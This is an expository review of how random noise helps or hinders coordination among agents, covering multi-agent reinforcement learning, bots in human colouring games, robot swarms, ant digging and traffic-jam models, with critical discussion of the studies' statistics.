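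Some teams received a bonus whenever a rover saw something it had not seen before. Others received a bonus for each rover's contribution to the team's joint exploration, measured by comparing what the rover observed with what it would have observed by staying put. When there were two targets and more rovers than either required, the individual bonus worked moderately well and the joint bonus worked better. When a single target needed the whole team of three to six rovers, teams with the individual bonus failed to observe it, while teams with the joint bonus achieved high rewards. These results are averages over ten runs. The joint bonus requires access to all the rovers' observations during training, so the rovers are decentralised only after training.

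What the team tries to cover also matters. In *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025) placed two agents in two rooms separated by a door that stays open only while one agent stands on a switch. Before the agents had any task, they practised covering either as many places as possible individually, as many combinations of their two positions as possible, or as many places as possible between them.

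With 50 steps per episode, individual exploration was worse than no practice. The agents became very good at covering the places they could reach alone, and their behaviour became almost deterministic. In the longer, 150-step version, covering combinations gave little benefit because two agents can produce many combinations without going through the door. Covering places as a team worked best because it rewards agents for going to different areas. Zamboni and colleagues ran each condition only four times, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

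Rewards for exploration can also distract a team from its task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) therefore lets agents explore as much as they can, provided the team maintains the performance it has already achieved. It reports consistent improvements over existing methods on three sets of benchmark tasks.

The advantage of acting as a team is much less reliable when cooperation is optional. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators for 200,000 episodes to chase two prey, with ten runs per condition. Either predator could catch prey alone. Both versions of the team learned values for joint actions. In one version, each predator explored independently and chose its action by averaging over what its partner might do. In the other, the predators explored together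 and chose the best joint action.

On a 5 by 5 grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, the second version cut the average time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The gain remained when Atif and colleagues switched exploration off, so it did not depend on the predators continuing to explore together. In the other small-grid settings, the second version helped little or not at all. On an 8 by 8 grid, it was 6 to 15 per cent slower in every setting.

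The likely reason is lack of experience. Each predator had five actions, so the team had 25 joint actions to try in every situation. On the large grid, the team had never tried its highest-rated joint action in 80 to 94 per cent of the situations it encountered, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the small grid. Untried actions looked best because their values started at zero and most rewards were negative. Exploring together also accounted for part of the slowdown, which shrank when the predators stopped making random moves.

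## Do a few noisy agents help a group solve a colouring problem?

A designer often controls only a few members of a group, while the rest are people or somebody else's machines. Network colouring, in which neighbours must have different colours, is a simple test of whether a few noisy members can help the others. Jones and colleagues mention two practical versions, timetabling classes that share rooms and assigning radio frequencies.

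The bowtie showed how agents with two colours get stuck. Here is a similar case with three colours. The double line marks a conflict.

```
orange               orange
       \            /
        green == green
       /            \
purple               purple
```

Each green agent has one neighbour of each colour, so it has one conflict whichever colour it picks. An agent that changes only when it can reduce its own conflicts therefore stays green. Breaking ties at random would get this group unstuck. If the green agent on the left tries orange, its orange neighbour can switch to purple, which completes the colouring. But if each green agent had two orange and two purple neighbours, it would face no tie and stay stuck, as in the bowtie.

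### Three bots among seventeen people

Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each on a new network of 20 nodes. A few nodes had many neighbours and most had few. Players had the minimum number of colours needed to solve their network, and some networks had 6 solutions while others had thousands. Each player received $2, plus a bonus of up to $3 that was larger the sooner the whole group finished, so nobody gained by keeping their own colour at the group's expense.

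In 180 of the games, three software agents, or bots, replaced three people without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the least common colour among its neighbours unless it already had one that was equally rare. In some treatments, it instead picked a colour at random 10 per cent of the time, and in others 30 per cent. The bots occupied the three nodes with the most neighbours (central), the three with the fewest (peripheral), or three random ones. The table shows how many of the 20 games in each treatment the players solved within five minutes, and the median time, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds.

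| Position of bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 (171 s) | 17 (103 s) | 10 (298 s) |
| Random | 9 (300 s) | 11 (269 s) | 10 (297 s) |
| Peripheral | 10 (267 s) | 13 (159 s) | 14 (71 s) |

People playing without bots solved 20 of 30 games (67 per cent), with a median time of 232.4 seconds. With central bots at 10 per cent noise, the median fell by 55.6 per cent to 103.1 seconds. No other treatment differed significantly from people alone. Bots did not help in general, as groups with bots solved only 59 per cent of their games across all nine treatments.

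In 20 further games, Shirado and Christakis fixed the three central nodes at colours taken from a known solution. Players solved 18 of these games, with a median time of 133 seconds, which was not significantly different from the result with central bots at 10 per cent noise (P = 0.675). Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots did as well with local information as fixed nodes did with advance knowledge of the network. But with only 20 games on each side, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. The comparison also understates what a central planner could do, since a planner who knew a full solution could assign all 20 colours and finish immediately. Fixing colours without knowing a solution is risky, because it can make the network unsolvable. This happened 62 per cent of the time when they simulated fixing three nodes at random colours.

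### How the bots affected people

Among central bots, only those with 10 per cent noise both reduced the number of conflicts and shortened the conflicts that no single player could resolve. Bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts, but the ones that no single player could resolve lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent noise shortened these but increased the number of conflicts overall.

The bots also changed how people played. In games without bots, people made a choice that increased their own conflicts at about 4 per cent of opportunities. They made such choices less often with noiseless central bots, and more often across the whole network with bots at 30 per cent noise. With bots at 10 per cent noise, well-connected people made them more often and poorly connected people less often. Unresolvable conflicts became shorter, even between people with no link to a bot. Shirado and Christakis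 attribute this to a cascade, in which a bot prompts its neighbours to change colour and their changes help people farther away. They also suggest that simple bots can teach people to play differently.

The cascade is easier to accept than the idea that the bots taught people to play differently. If a neighbour changes colour just before a person clicks, that person may create a conflict by accident, and this will happen more often when neighbours change colour frequently. Some of the extra deviations may therefore be late reactions rather than a new way of playing. Shirado and Christakis assigned the bots at random, so they can show that the bots affected how people played, but not that this effect solved the games.

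In a follow-up with 340 new players on the same 20 networks, labels showed which neighbours were bots but not how the bots behaved. Games typically took 153 seconds, compared with 103 seconds without labels. The difference was not significant (P = 0.435), but 20 games are too few to rule out that labelling removes part of the benefit. One player reported changing colour repeatedly so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. In the main experiment, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, even though some noise helped the group.

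### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison between groups of people alone and groups with central bots at 10 per cent noise gave P = 0.015, but it was one of nine such comparisons. If bots had no effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one would give a P value this low about 13 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the P value by the number of tests, raises it to 0.135, above the usual limit of 0.05. This correction is somewhat too strict because all nine comparisons share a control group. Shirado and Christakis first tested whether all the groups could have the same distribution of solution times, and rejected this (P = 0.024). But that result could come from a difference between two bot treatments, so a correction is still needed.

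Other analyses are more favourable to noise. When Shirado and Christakis allowed for the number of solutions each network had, the P value for the same comparison fell to 0.005, or 0.045 after the Bonferroni correction. They also compared noisy bots with noiseless ones across all three positions, which is a better test of noise because both groups contain bots. At any given moment, unsolved games with 10 per cent noise were about 1.7 times as likely to be solved as those with noiseless bots (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 2.8).

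The median times are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Games with peripheral bots at 30 per cent noise had the lowest median, 71 seconds, but did not differ significantly from games played by people alone. The difference in the share of games solved, 85 per cent against 67 per cent, is also weak evidence by itself, since Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.2.

A small amount of noise at well-connected nodes probably helps, especially on networks with few solutions, where the statistical model's estimate of the benefit was largest. But this treatment was the best of nine, so luck probably contributed to its result, and the true reduction in time is probably smaller than 55.6 per cent. A replication could avoid most of these difficulties by comparing only this treatment with noiseless central bots and with groups with no bots.

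Groups did worse with software agents in a different game, which Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) studied in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*. Thirty players in three colours swapped places on a network to bring their own colour together. Groups of people alone reached the maximum score in all four of their games, but groups of 15 people and 15 software agents on average did not reach it within the 15 rounds allowed. The agents imitated cooperative people from an earlier experiment. Takko and colleagues did not vary the agents' noise, so the result does not show whether noise helps.

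The colouring game is also unusual because a temporary conflict harms an individual only if it delays the group. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, notes that people with local incentives might be unwilling to give up a good local choice, like a hunter who can catch a rabbit alone.

### Which random rule suits artificial agents?

Jones and colleagues replaced the people with artificial agents and simulated groups of 50 or 500 on networks that can be solved with two colours. The agents had an average of 2 or 20 neighbours and updated one at a time. Some minimised their own conflicts, while others also made random choices.

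With constant noise, the best setting depended on the network. Agents with 20 neighbours already had good information, and randomness only hindered them. In groups of 50 agents with two neighbours each, having many agents deviate rarely worked best. In groups of 500 with two neighbours each, no setting worked well.

A rough calculation shows why the same amount of noise does more harm in a larger group. If every agent chooses at random between two colours 10 per cent of the time, it picks the wrong one in about 5 per cent of its updates. Even if these mistakes never spread, the chance that no agent has the wrong colour at a given moment is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, for 50 agents, and less than one in 100 billion for 500. To have the same chance as the smaller group, the larger one would need about a tenth of the noise, and it would then be much slower to leave each local trap.

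Constant noise also breaks up a solution after the group has found it. In the experiment with people, the game ended as soon as the group solved the problem. If it had continued, one of three bots with 10 per cent noise would have changed colour after about eight seconds on average. This would make constant noise unsuitable for assigning radio channels, where devices need to keep the solution they find.

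Conditional noise generally did better because agents without conflicts keep their colour. But in large networks with many links, one random choice can put many neighbours in conflict, and they may then choose randomly too. The stricter rule that Jones and colleagues tested solves this by making an agent in conflict wait until its neighbours have stopped changing colour. When nearly all agents followed this rule, they almost always found a solution, whatever the network's size or density. People may do something similar. Cebrian, Paturi and Ricketts (2012), in *Experimental study of the impact of historical information in human coordination*, found that how people resolve a colouring conflict depends on what has recently happened around it.

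If only a few agents can be noisy, constant noise works better than conditional noise, as it did in the bowtie. With 15 per cent of agents noisy, as in the experiment with people, the bowtie's chance of permanent gridlock is 9 per cent under constant noise and 17 per cent under conditional noise. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be why three bots had so much influence. In their simulations, agents that only minimised conflicts did best at first, but the noisy groups overtook them later.

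### When neighbours move at the same time

Many real devices do not take turns. If all the agents in a two-colour network are green and react at the same time, they all turn orange, then green again, forever. Programmers call this thrashing. In *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare two methods of coordinating such agents.

In the distributed stochastic algorithm, an agent that could reduce its conflicts does so only with probability *p*, called the activation probability. Two neighbours that are both green end up with different colours with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), as in the XOR game. If every agent starts green, one round therefore resolves half of the conflicts on average when *p* is 0.5, but only 18 per cent when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9.

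The best activation probability, *p*, is lower when more neighbours want to move. An agent can be sure of the improvement it expects only if its neighbours stay put. If *d* neighbours also want to move, the chance that the agent moves and they do not is *p*(1 − *p*)^d, which is highest at *p* = 1/(*d* + 1). The best *p* is therefore 1/2 with one such neighbour and 1/10 with nine. As the group settles, fewer agents want to move, so a low *p* then wastes time.

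This randomness affects only when an agent makes an improving move. It prevents thrashing but cannot free the bowtie, because no agent there has an improving move. Some versions of the algorithm also allow moves that leave the number of conflicts unchanged, which would free the three-colour group in the diagram.

Distributed breakout can get the bowtie unstuck without randomness. Neighbours tell each other how much they could improve, and only the one with the most to gain moves. If nobody can improve, the agents in conflict raise the penalty for that conflict. In the bowtie, the two central agents start with a penalty of 1 for sharing a colour, but if either changed, it would have two new conflicts with a penalty of 1 each. Changing becomes worthwhile once they have raised the first penalty to 3. They use their names to decide who moves, and that agent's outer neighbours then adjust.

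Zhang and Wittenburg (2002) proved in *Distributed Breakout Revisited* that on a network of *n* agents without loops, such as the bowtie, the number of steps this method takes to find a solution grows no faster than *n*². They also found a network with loops on which it never finishes. Two randomised versions avoided such failures in their experiments and otherwise performed about as well. Memory and communication can therefore replace much of the randomness, but they do not guarantee a solution on every network.

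### Randomising only while in conflict

Some agents cannot communicate or even see their neighbours' colours. Duffy, Bordenave and Leith (2011), in *Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction*, consider Wi-Fi networks choosing radio channels. A router's signal can cause interference too far away to be decoded, so the router may not know which networks it disturbs or what channels they use. It can detect only whether any neighbour is on its own channel. It therefore cannot use distributed breakout or even the basic rule of choosing the least common colour.

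Clifford and Leith devised a random rule for this situation, and *Learning-Based Constraint Satisfaction With Sensing Restrictions* (2012) extends it to agents that cannot detect all their conflicts. Each agent assigns a probability to each colour, all equal at first, and draws a colour according to those probabilities. If the colour causes no conflict, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent moves some of that colour's probability to the other colours and draws again.

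Duffy and colleagues prove that agents using a rule of this kind find a solution with probability 1 if one exists, and then keep it. If a new transmitter later causes a conflict, the affected agents start drawing again without anyone telling them to. Agents without conflicts do not block the search permanently, because a neighbour's draw can put them in conflict. In the bowtie, when a central agent draws orange, its two orange neighbours are now in conflict and start drawing as well.

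Duffy and colleagues tested their method on random logic problems with up to a thousand variables. It took about as long as WalkSAT, an efficient random search program that can see the whole problem. This is good evidence that a lack of communication need not slow the search, but difficult colouring problems can still take a very long time.

Spare colours make the problem much easier. Checco and Leith (2014), in *Fast, Responsive Decentralised Graph Colouring*, present a method that needs no messages. Its running time grows no faster than *N* log *N* for *N* agents, provided there are more colours than any agent has neighbours. An agent with four neighbours and five colours always has a colour that none of its neighbours is using, so it cannot get stuck in a local trap. Randomness is then needed only to stop neighbours from repeatedly choosing the same free colour. If the agents could see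 their neighbours' colours and take turns, they would all be free of conflict after one turn each, without randomness.

### How people deviate without bots

People do not always play best replies, so a human group has some noise of its own. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) tested whether this noise is enough to change a group's behaviour. Twenty people played 150 rounds in a ring, each linked to four others. Half received a bonus for choosing red and half for choosing blue, and everyone earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' previous choices. Across this experiment and a second one, 96 per cent of decisions were best replies.

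With a bonus of 1, everybody choosing their own favourite colour is an equilibrium that pays each person 3. If they all chose the same colour, those who preferred it would earn 5 and the others 4. Two well-placed deviations are enough to start a cascade towards a single colour, and all three groups with this bonus soon agreed on one colour and kept it. With a bonus of 3, a few deviations cannot start such a cascade, and all three groups kept both colours. Accidental or deliberate deviations by people can therefore free a group from a suboptimal equilibrium, although three groups per condition is a small sample.

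Mäs and Helbing also found that people deviated less when doing so lowered their payoff more. The formula for log-linear learning fitted their data well at β = 1.5, which implies a deviation rate of about 18 per cent when deviating lowers the payoff by 1 and about 1 per cent when it lowers it by 3. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax had studied individual deviations in a similar network game in 2016. Lim and Neary consider that study less suited to detecting the effect of payoff losses, because half of its treatments had only six payoff levels (*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, 2016).

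Lim and Neary's experiment had 240 students in groups of 20. In each of 200 rounds, every student chose one action to play against everyone else in the group. Each group contained two types of player, who preferred different actions. More than 92 per cent of choices were best replies, but deviation rates varied widely. In one version of the game, when action *a* was the best reply, players who preferred *a* deviated 2 per cent of the time and the others 21 per cent. Players deviated 53 per cent of the time after a deviation and 3 per cent of the time after a best reply. Deviations also became rarer over time. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

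Unlike Mäs and Helbing, Lim and Neary report that deviations depended only on the payoff from the best reply, not on the payoff from deviating. The effects of the two payoffs are hard to separate in their game, because each extra player who chooses *a* raises the payoff from *a* and lowers the payoff from the alternative. The effect of the best-reply payoff was clear in only one of their three games.

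These results contradict the uniform errors assumed in many models of rare deviations, but more realistic errors did not predict the outcome better. In all three of Lim and Neary's games, the groups ended up at the equilibrium that uniform errors would favour in the long run. A model in which people deviate only towards their preferred action predicted the wrong equilibrium in two of the three. This is weak support for uniform errors, because 200 rounds may be too few to show long-run behaviour.

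How people respond to a deviation also matters. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other equilibrium was risk-dominant. Their reactions when someone left an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the theory that noise favours the risk-dominant one.

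## Does random movement clear jams in robot swarms?

A robot in a crowd can move only where there is room, whereas an agent in the colouring game can change colour whatever its neighbours are doing. A random turn therefore helps a robot only if it points towards a gap. Liu and colleagues worked out how much randomness robots need to find such gaps, and how much time they lose by wandering when nothing is in their way.

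### A noisy walk to the goal

With constant noise, a robot draws each heading from a bell curve centred on the direction of its goal. The spread of the curve, σ, is the noise level. The robot stops whenever another robot is in its 120-degree sensing cone, and draws new headings until one leaves the cone clear and it can drive on. When it reaches its goal, it gets a new one at a random place in the 40-by-40-metre arena. In the main simulations, the cone reaches two metres ahead, and the robots drive at half a metre per second in steps of about a second.

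Without noise in their movement, the robots form small, irregular clusters. A little noise breaks these up, but larger, rounder clusters persist. With slightly more noise, almost the whole team collects in a single jam, which dissolves above a critical noise level. Liu and colleagues call the state below this level the jammed phase and the state above it the dilute phase. The team reaches almost no goals in the jammed phase. It performs best just above the critical level, because any further noise only makes the robots' routes longer.

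The table shows this trade-off, calculated from their formulas. The last column is the average time that two robots stay blocked after meeting head-on.

| Noise level σ | Path length compared with a straight line | Steps until a head-on pair is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (14°) | 1.03 | 18,000 |
| 0.5 (29°) | 1.13 | 14 |
| 0.75 (43°) | 1.32 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 (57°) | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 (86°) | 3.08 | 1.4 |

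Random turns lengthen paths because a step at an angle θ to the goal makes only cos θ as much progress as a direct one. Averaged over the bell curve, progress falls to e^(−σ²/2) of its full value. A head-on block ends only when at least one of the two robots turns by more than 60 degrees. At σ = 0.75, each robot does so in about 16 per cent of its draws, so neither does about 70 per cent of the time, and the pair takes 3.3 steps on average to clear the block. Doubling σ to 1.5 cuts that average by about two steps but makes trips 2.3 times as long.

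More noise can even increase the total time that robots spend blocked. For a team of 30, the formulas give a critical noise level of about σ = 1.0. At that level, an average trip takes 63 seconds, and the robot is blocked about six times, for a total of 12 seconds. At σ = 1.5, each block is shorter, but the trip takes so much longer (110 seconds) that the robot is blocked about 11 times, for a total of 15 seconds. A lone robot driving straight would need 31 seconds for the trip.

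Clearing a big jam takes more noise than separating two robots that meet head-on, because a robot at the jam's edge has to turn much further. Liu and colleagues estimate that it must turn about 105 degrees away from its goal to find free floor. At σ = 0.75, this happens about once in 140 steps, and the robot must then work its way round the jam. At the critical noise level, robots leave a big jam as fast as others run into it. This level rises with team size, from about 0.7 for 10 robots to 1.4 for 60, because a larger jam is easier to hit and takes longer to get round.

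By the same formulas, the best team for this arena has about 50 robots with σ at about 1.25, and reaches 0.57 goals per second. If 50 robots could drive straight without getting in each other's way, they would reach 1.6 per second. Constant noise therefore prevents a standstill, but the team still reaches goals at only about a third of the rate possible without traffic.

### When driving straight is best

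Casiulis, Hexner and Levine (2021), in *Self-propulsion and self-navigation*, found that agents in an uncrowded space do best with no noise. They simulated thousands of discs, each heading for its own target. The discs keep pushing when they touch, whereas the robots stop for one another. Without noise, the discs flowed freely when they covered less than about 23 per cent of the floor. Above this density, they froze into solid jams with empty space around them.

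Below a density of 23 per cent, a small amount of noise only slowed the discs down. Above it, they travelled fastest with just enough noise to prevent a jam. The best noise level therefore jumps from zero to a positive value at that density, rather than rising gradually.

Casiulis and colleagues attribute the jams to a feedback loop. A disc whose target lies in the open soon reaches it, and a new disc with a new target takes its place. A disc whose target lies inside a cluster cannot reach it. Over time, more and more of the remaining targets lie inside or behind clusters, so more discs head into the clusters and make them grow.

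Making the discs turn slowly can also prevent these frozen jams. In one version of the model, discs turn gradually towards their targets, and Casiulis and colleagues varied the turning speed. Without noise, slowly turning discs still formed dense clusters, but these kept moving, whereas clusters of quickly turning discs froze. The crowd locks because every disc heads persistently and directly for its target, and noise is one of several ways to make routes less direct. However, a slowly turning disc that narrowly misses its target may spiral round it.

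Since the best noise level lies at the edge of the jammed phase, a designer should aim slightly above it. The extra noise makes trips a little longer, but slightly too little noise can bring the whole team to a halt. Liu and colleagues' formula errs towards too much noise because it overestimates how hard it is to leave a big jam. A designer who does not know how many robots will be on the floor needs a wider margin, which makes every robot's trips longer when the floor is nearly empty.

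### Trials with physical robots

Liu and colleagues tested constant noise on small wheeled robots in an arena 1.2 metres across. They ran six trials of 300 seconds for each combination of team size and noise level. As in the earlier simulations, teams reached more goals as noise increased up to a point, then fewer as it increased further. Larger teams needed more noise to reach the most goals. In new simulations matched to the physical set-up, the best tested noise level was the same as in the trials for every team size except five robots, for which it was 0.5 in the trials and 0.75, the next level tested, in simulation.

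This is good evidence that the effect persists despite uneven motors, delayed sensing and robots that sometimes stall. It is weaker evidence that anyone could predict the best noise level in advance, because Liu and colleagues took the speeds and sensing range for the matched simulations from the trials. The robots also relied on centralised sensing, although their movement rule was decentralised. An overhead camera, rather than the robots' own sensors, tracked their positions, and a robot stopped when it received a message that its cone was occupied.

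The formulas are less reliable than the simulations. They assume that only two robots collide at a time, so they leave out the pile-ups common in dense crowds. They also treat a turn of almost a full circle as a very large turn, although the robot ends up facing almost the same way, and this matters more as noise increases. For teams of 128 and 256 in the large arena, the estimate of the critical noise level is unusable. The predicted best settings were close to the simulated ones except where the best team was large, for instance when robots had narrower or shorter sensing cones.

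Noise does have the advantage of making such formulas possible. In an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Liu explains that a very random crowd is easier to analyse because researchers can use average distances and times instead of following every encounter.

### Noise only when blocked

Constant noise has to be strong enough to clear jams but weak enough to keep the robots on course. Conditional noise avoids this conflict because a robot turns at random only when it is blocked, so robots that meet no others take no detour. A blocked robot picks its new heading from the full circle. Two thirds of these headings are more than 60 degrees from the original one, so a head-on pair is free after 1.1 steps on average. With constant noise, a robot that picked from the full circle would never make progress towards its goal.

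The twofold advantage of conditional noise in simulation may overstate how much the timing of the noise matters, because Liu and colleagues also gave the robots using it longer steps so that each random move would take them somewhere useful. They did not test conditional noise on the physical robots.

The central planner in the comparison uses Cooperative A\*. The robots plan their routes one after another, and each avoids the places and times that earlier robots have reserved in a shared ledger. Conditional noise did about as well as the planner while the arena was fairly empty. It fell behind as the team grew, and its best rate was about 30 per cent of the planner's best. An even better planner might widen the gap, because planning one robot at a time does not guarantee the fastest routes for the team. No known method can find those routes efficiently for every large team.

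Conditional noise outperforms the planner by a factor of 80 only when goals are counted per second of computing time. On that measure, it also beats constant noise by a factor of 1.6. The measure matters less to a warehouse owner with expensive robots and a cheap computer, who would rather have the planner's threefold increase in deliveries. Conditional noise makes more sense for robots that are too small to carry a radio or cannot reliably report their positions, because a planner cannot direct them.

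### Right-hand rules and priorities

Robots can also resolve a standoff with a fixed rule. Like the walkers in the corridor, two robots that meet head-on pass at the first attempt if both step to their own right. In a related method from Grover and colleagues, blocked robots circle each other at a safe distance until they have swapped places, then continue to their goals.

Engineers sometimes add a small random push to such controllers instead. Accidental irregularities did not free Grover and colleagues' physical robots, so the push probably needs to be large enough to move robots partway round each other. Otherwise the controller's goal-seeking part may steer them back into the jam.

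A right-hand rule requires free space on the right. In a narrow aisle or a dense crowd, one robot has to back away, and the robots need a way to decide which. Keisuke Okumura and colleagues published a method for this in 2019, called priority inheritance with backtracking. The method divides the floor into a grid of cells and gives every robot a priority. If robot A tries to enter a cell occupied by a lower-priority robot B, B inherits A's priority for that step and has to find another cell. B may then displace a robot C, which inherits the same priority. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, it reports this back along the chain, and the others try different cells.

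A robot's priority rises until it reaches its goal, so every robot eventually has the highest priority. Okumura and colleagues proved that each robot then reaches its goal in finite time, provided that any two adjacent cells lie on a loop. A dead-end aisle violates this condition, because a robot at the closed end cannot get out of the way. The method also requires robots to exchange messages with their neighbours, and no two robots can have the same priority. Identical robots could avoid ties by each drawing a random number once.

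Liu and colleagues did not compare conditional noise with a right-hand rule or a priority rule, so their results do not show whether conditional noise is the best rule for robots that can sense or talk to only their neighbours.

### Ants that stay out of the way

A random change of heading achieves little in a tunnel barely wide enough for two, because the only ways to go are forwards and back. Fire ants dig such tunnels without jamming them. Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) painted groups of 30 ants in different colours and filmed them digging for 48 hours (*Collective clog control*). Between a fifth and a third of the ants never entered the tunnel. *Ants know the secret to avoiding traffic jams* (Berkowitz, 2018) reports that 30 per cent of them did 70 per cent of the work. Ants that went in often turned back without any soil, especially when others were crowding the end of the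 tunnel.

The idle ants were able to dig. When Aguilar and colleagues removed the five most active diggers, others took their place, and the tunnel grew about as fast as before.

A simulation showed how idleness and retreat work together. If ants in a tunnel two ants wide never turn back, four of them can form a permanent clog, with two going in and two coming out. The simulation therefore had each blocked incoming ant turn back with probability 0.34 at each time step, a form of conditional noise. When all 30 ants were equally likely to enter, they needed to turn back a lot to dig well. When a few ants did most of the work, they needed to turn back only a little, because large clogs seldom formed. A search program that adjusted each ant's probability of entering reached a very unequal division of labour even when it started from an equal one.

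Randomness helps only because it keeps the number of ants in the tunnel low. In the team's simplest model, the tunnel is so narrow that only the first ant in can reach the end, and any ant behind it is an obstacle. The ideal arrangement involves no randomness, with one ant doing all the digging and going straight back in after each load. Ants outside cannot tell how many are already in the tunnel, so entering only some of the time is a rough way to limit the number. Single-track railways solved the same problem by requiring a driver to hold a physical token to enter the line.

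The researchers then built digging robots and gave them three strategies, described in *Supplementary Materials for Collective clog control* (2018). In the first, every robot returned to the tunnel right after delivering a load. Berkowitz reports that three such robots dug faster than two, but that a fourth caused a jam that stopped the work. In the second, a robot could give up if it had not reached the end of the tunnel within a set time, so clogs broke up sooner. In the third, each robot had its own probability of going back in, some high and some low, so clogs were rarer and the robots used less energy. The experiments used at most four robots and three trials per condition, so they illustrate how the strategies work but are weak evidence of how large the benefits are.

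A later study, *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2022), let the robots develop the unequal division of labour themselves. All the robots started out equally likely to go in and dig. Each became more likely to go in again after bringing out a load, and less likely after coming back with nothing. Chance differences in early success grew until some robots did most of the digging and others mostly rested. The robots broke symmetry without names, messages or a leader, and the team dug faster than with fixed probabilities.

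How often robots should give up also depended on the length of the tunnel. A robot that turns back in a long tunnel wastes a long trip, so the robots became less likely to give up as the tunnel grew. In preliminary tests, unequal workloads worked better than simple random retreat in tunnels about ten body lengths long, but not in tunnels of about four.

### Agreeing on where to go

Robots with plenty of room can still get stuck on a decision. Suppose a swarm must choose the better of two sites. Each robot favours one site, and the better it judges that site to be, the longer it broadcasts its opinion. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues compare two rules for how a robot should use the messages it receives in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2026).

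Under the direct-switch rule, a robot adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Robots that favour the better site broadcast more, so their share grows until all the robots agree. A designer may also want a robot to sometimes ignore its neighbours and adopt whichever option it happens to sense at its own position, because this lets the swarm notice when conditions change. In the model of Zakir and colleagues, stubborn robots and tampered messages have the same average effect.

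If the two sites are equally good, copying favours neither, because robots switch from A to B as often as from B to A. Independent updates that are equally likely to favour either site then move the swarm towards an even split, and nothing counteracts them. A small difference in quality helps only a little. If the worse site is 92 per cent as good as the better one and robots act independently in 5 per cent of updates, 77 per cent of robots end up on the better site in the basic equations. If they act independently in 20 per cent of updates, only 58 per cent do. Independent observations can also mislead, for example when the worse option is easier to find. In the robot version of the model, the swarm split evenly when 5 per cent of updates were independent and about three quarters of those favoured the worse option.

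The second rule, cross-inhibition, imitates honeybees choosing a nest. A robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided instead of adopting it, and stops broadcasting until it takes up the next opinion it hears. Robots in the minority hear conflicting opinions more often than those in the majority, so they fall silent more often, and most then join the majority. This feedback turns a slight lead into a clear decision. With two equally good sites and 5 per cent independent updates, 97 per cent of the robots end up on one site, according to the equations.

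Cross-inhibition keeps working with a much higher share of independent updates than direct-switch does. With equally good sites, the swarm stops agreeing when independent updates make up about 40 per cent of all updates. The limit is about 17 per cent in a variant where a robot switches sides immediately after its own observation conflicts with its current choice. Cross-inhibition is also faster, and its speed hardly depends on swarm size, whereas direct-switch slows down as the swarm grows.

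But the feedback can also turn a chance lead for the worse site into a firm decision. Large swarms make this mistake less often, because chance leads are smaller relative to their size. A moderate amount of independent behaviour can prevent it altogether. If robots' own observations tend to favour the better option, the swarm can't sustain agreement on the worse one once robots rely on those observations often enough. Zakir and colleagues stress that the trap itself disappears, rather than random fluctuations shaking the swarm out of it. The stag hunters went through the same kind of change, with a worse result, when they gave up on stag once exploration passed a threshold. Once the trap has disappeared, more independence only weakens the swarm's agreement.

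Zakir and colleagues tested these predictions in 24 runs with 50 small robots, which had to choose between red and blue on a tiled floor. The outcomes followed the model's trends, but the runs were spread over several conditions and were too few to measure how often cross-inhibition picks the worse option. The researchers recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that have to act on their own, such as robots deciding which fire to fight first. They see some value in direct-switch when a person makes the final decision, because the operator can tell from a swarm that stays divided that the options are close.

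## Does randomness ease or cause congestion on roads?

A blocked robot may find a gap by turning at random, but a car in a single lane can only change its speed. Drivers who change speed at random create jams. Randomness can be harmless or even useful, though, when drivers choose a route or settle who goes first at a junction.

### Jams out of nothing

In 1992 Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg published a model of single-lane traffic that is still the standard simple account of jams without an obvious cause. The road is a row of 7.5-metre cells, each with room for one car. A car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. *The Nagel-Schreckenberg model revisited* puts a step at about one second, so a speed of 1 is about 27 kilometres per hour and the usual maximum of 5 is about 135. In each step, all the drivers do the following at the same time.

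1. They accelerate by 1, unless they are already at the maximum speed.
2. If their speed is now greater than the number of empty cells in front of them, they slow down to that number.
3. With probability *p*, they slow down by a further 1, unless they have already stopped.
4. They move forward by as many cells as their speed.

Suppose a long line of cars moves at speed 2, with two empty cells in front of each. Without the third step, they continue like this forever. If car A brakes at random once, car B behind it has to slow to 1 for a second, then car C does, and so on down the line, but no car stops. If B also brakes at random while slowing down for A, it stops, and the cars behind it have to stop in turn. The table shows how far each car moves.

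| Car | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (random braking) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 (random braking) | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The standstill moves backwards by one car per second. Drivers at the front of a jam may also brake at random as they pull away, so more cars can join the back than leave the front. *Vehicular Traffic* shows such jams forming at *p* = 0.25 with a fifth of the cells full, and describes the randomness as essential to triggering them. When there are few cars, the gaps between them are large enough to absorb random braking, so jams do not form.

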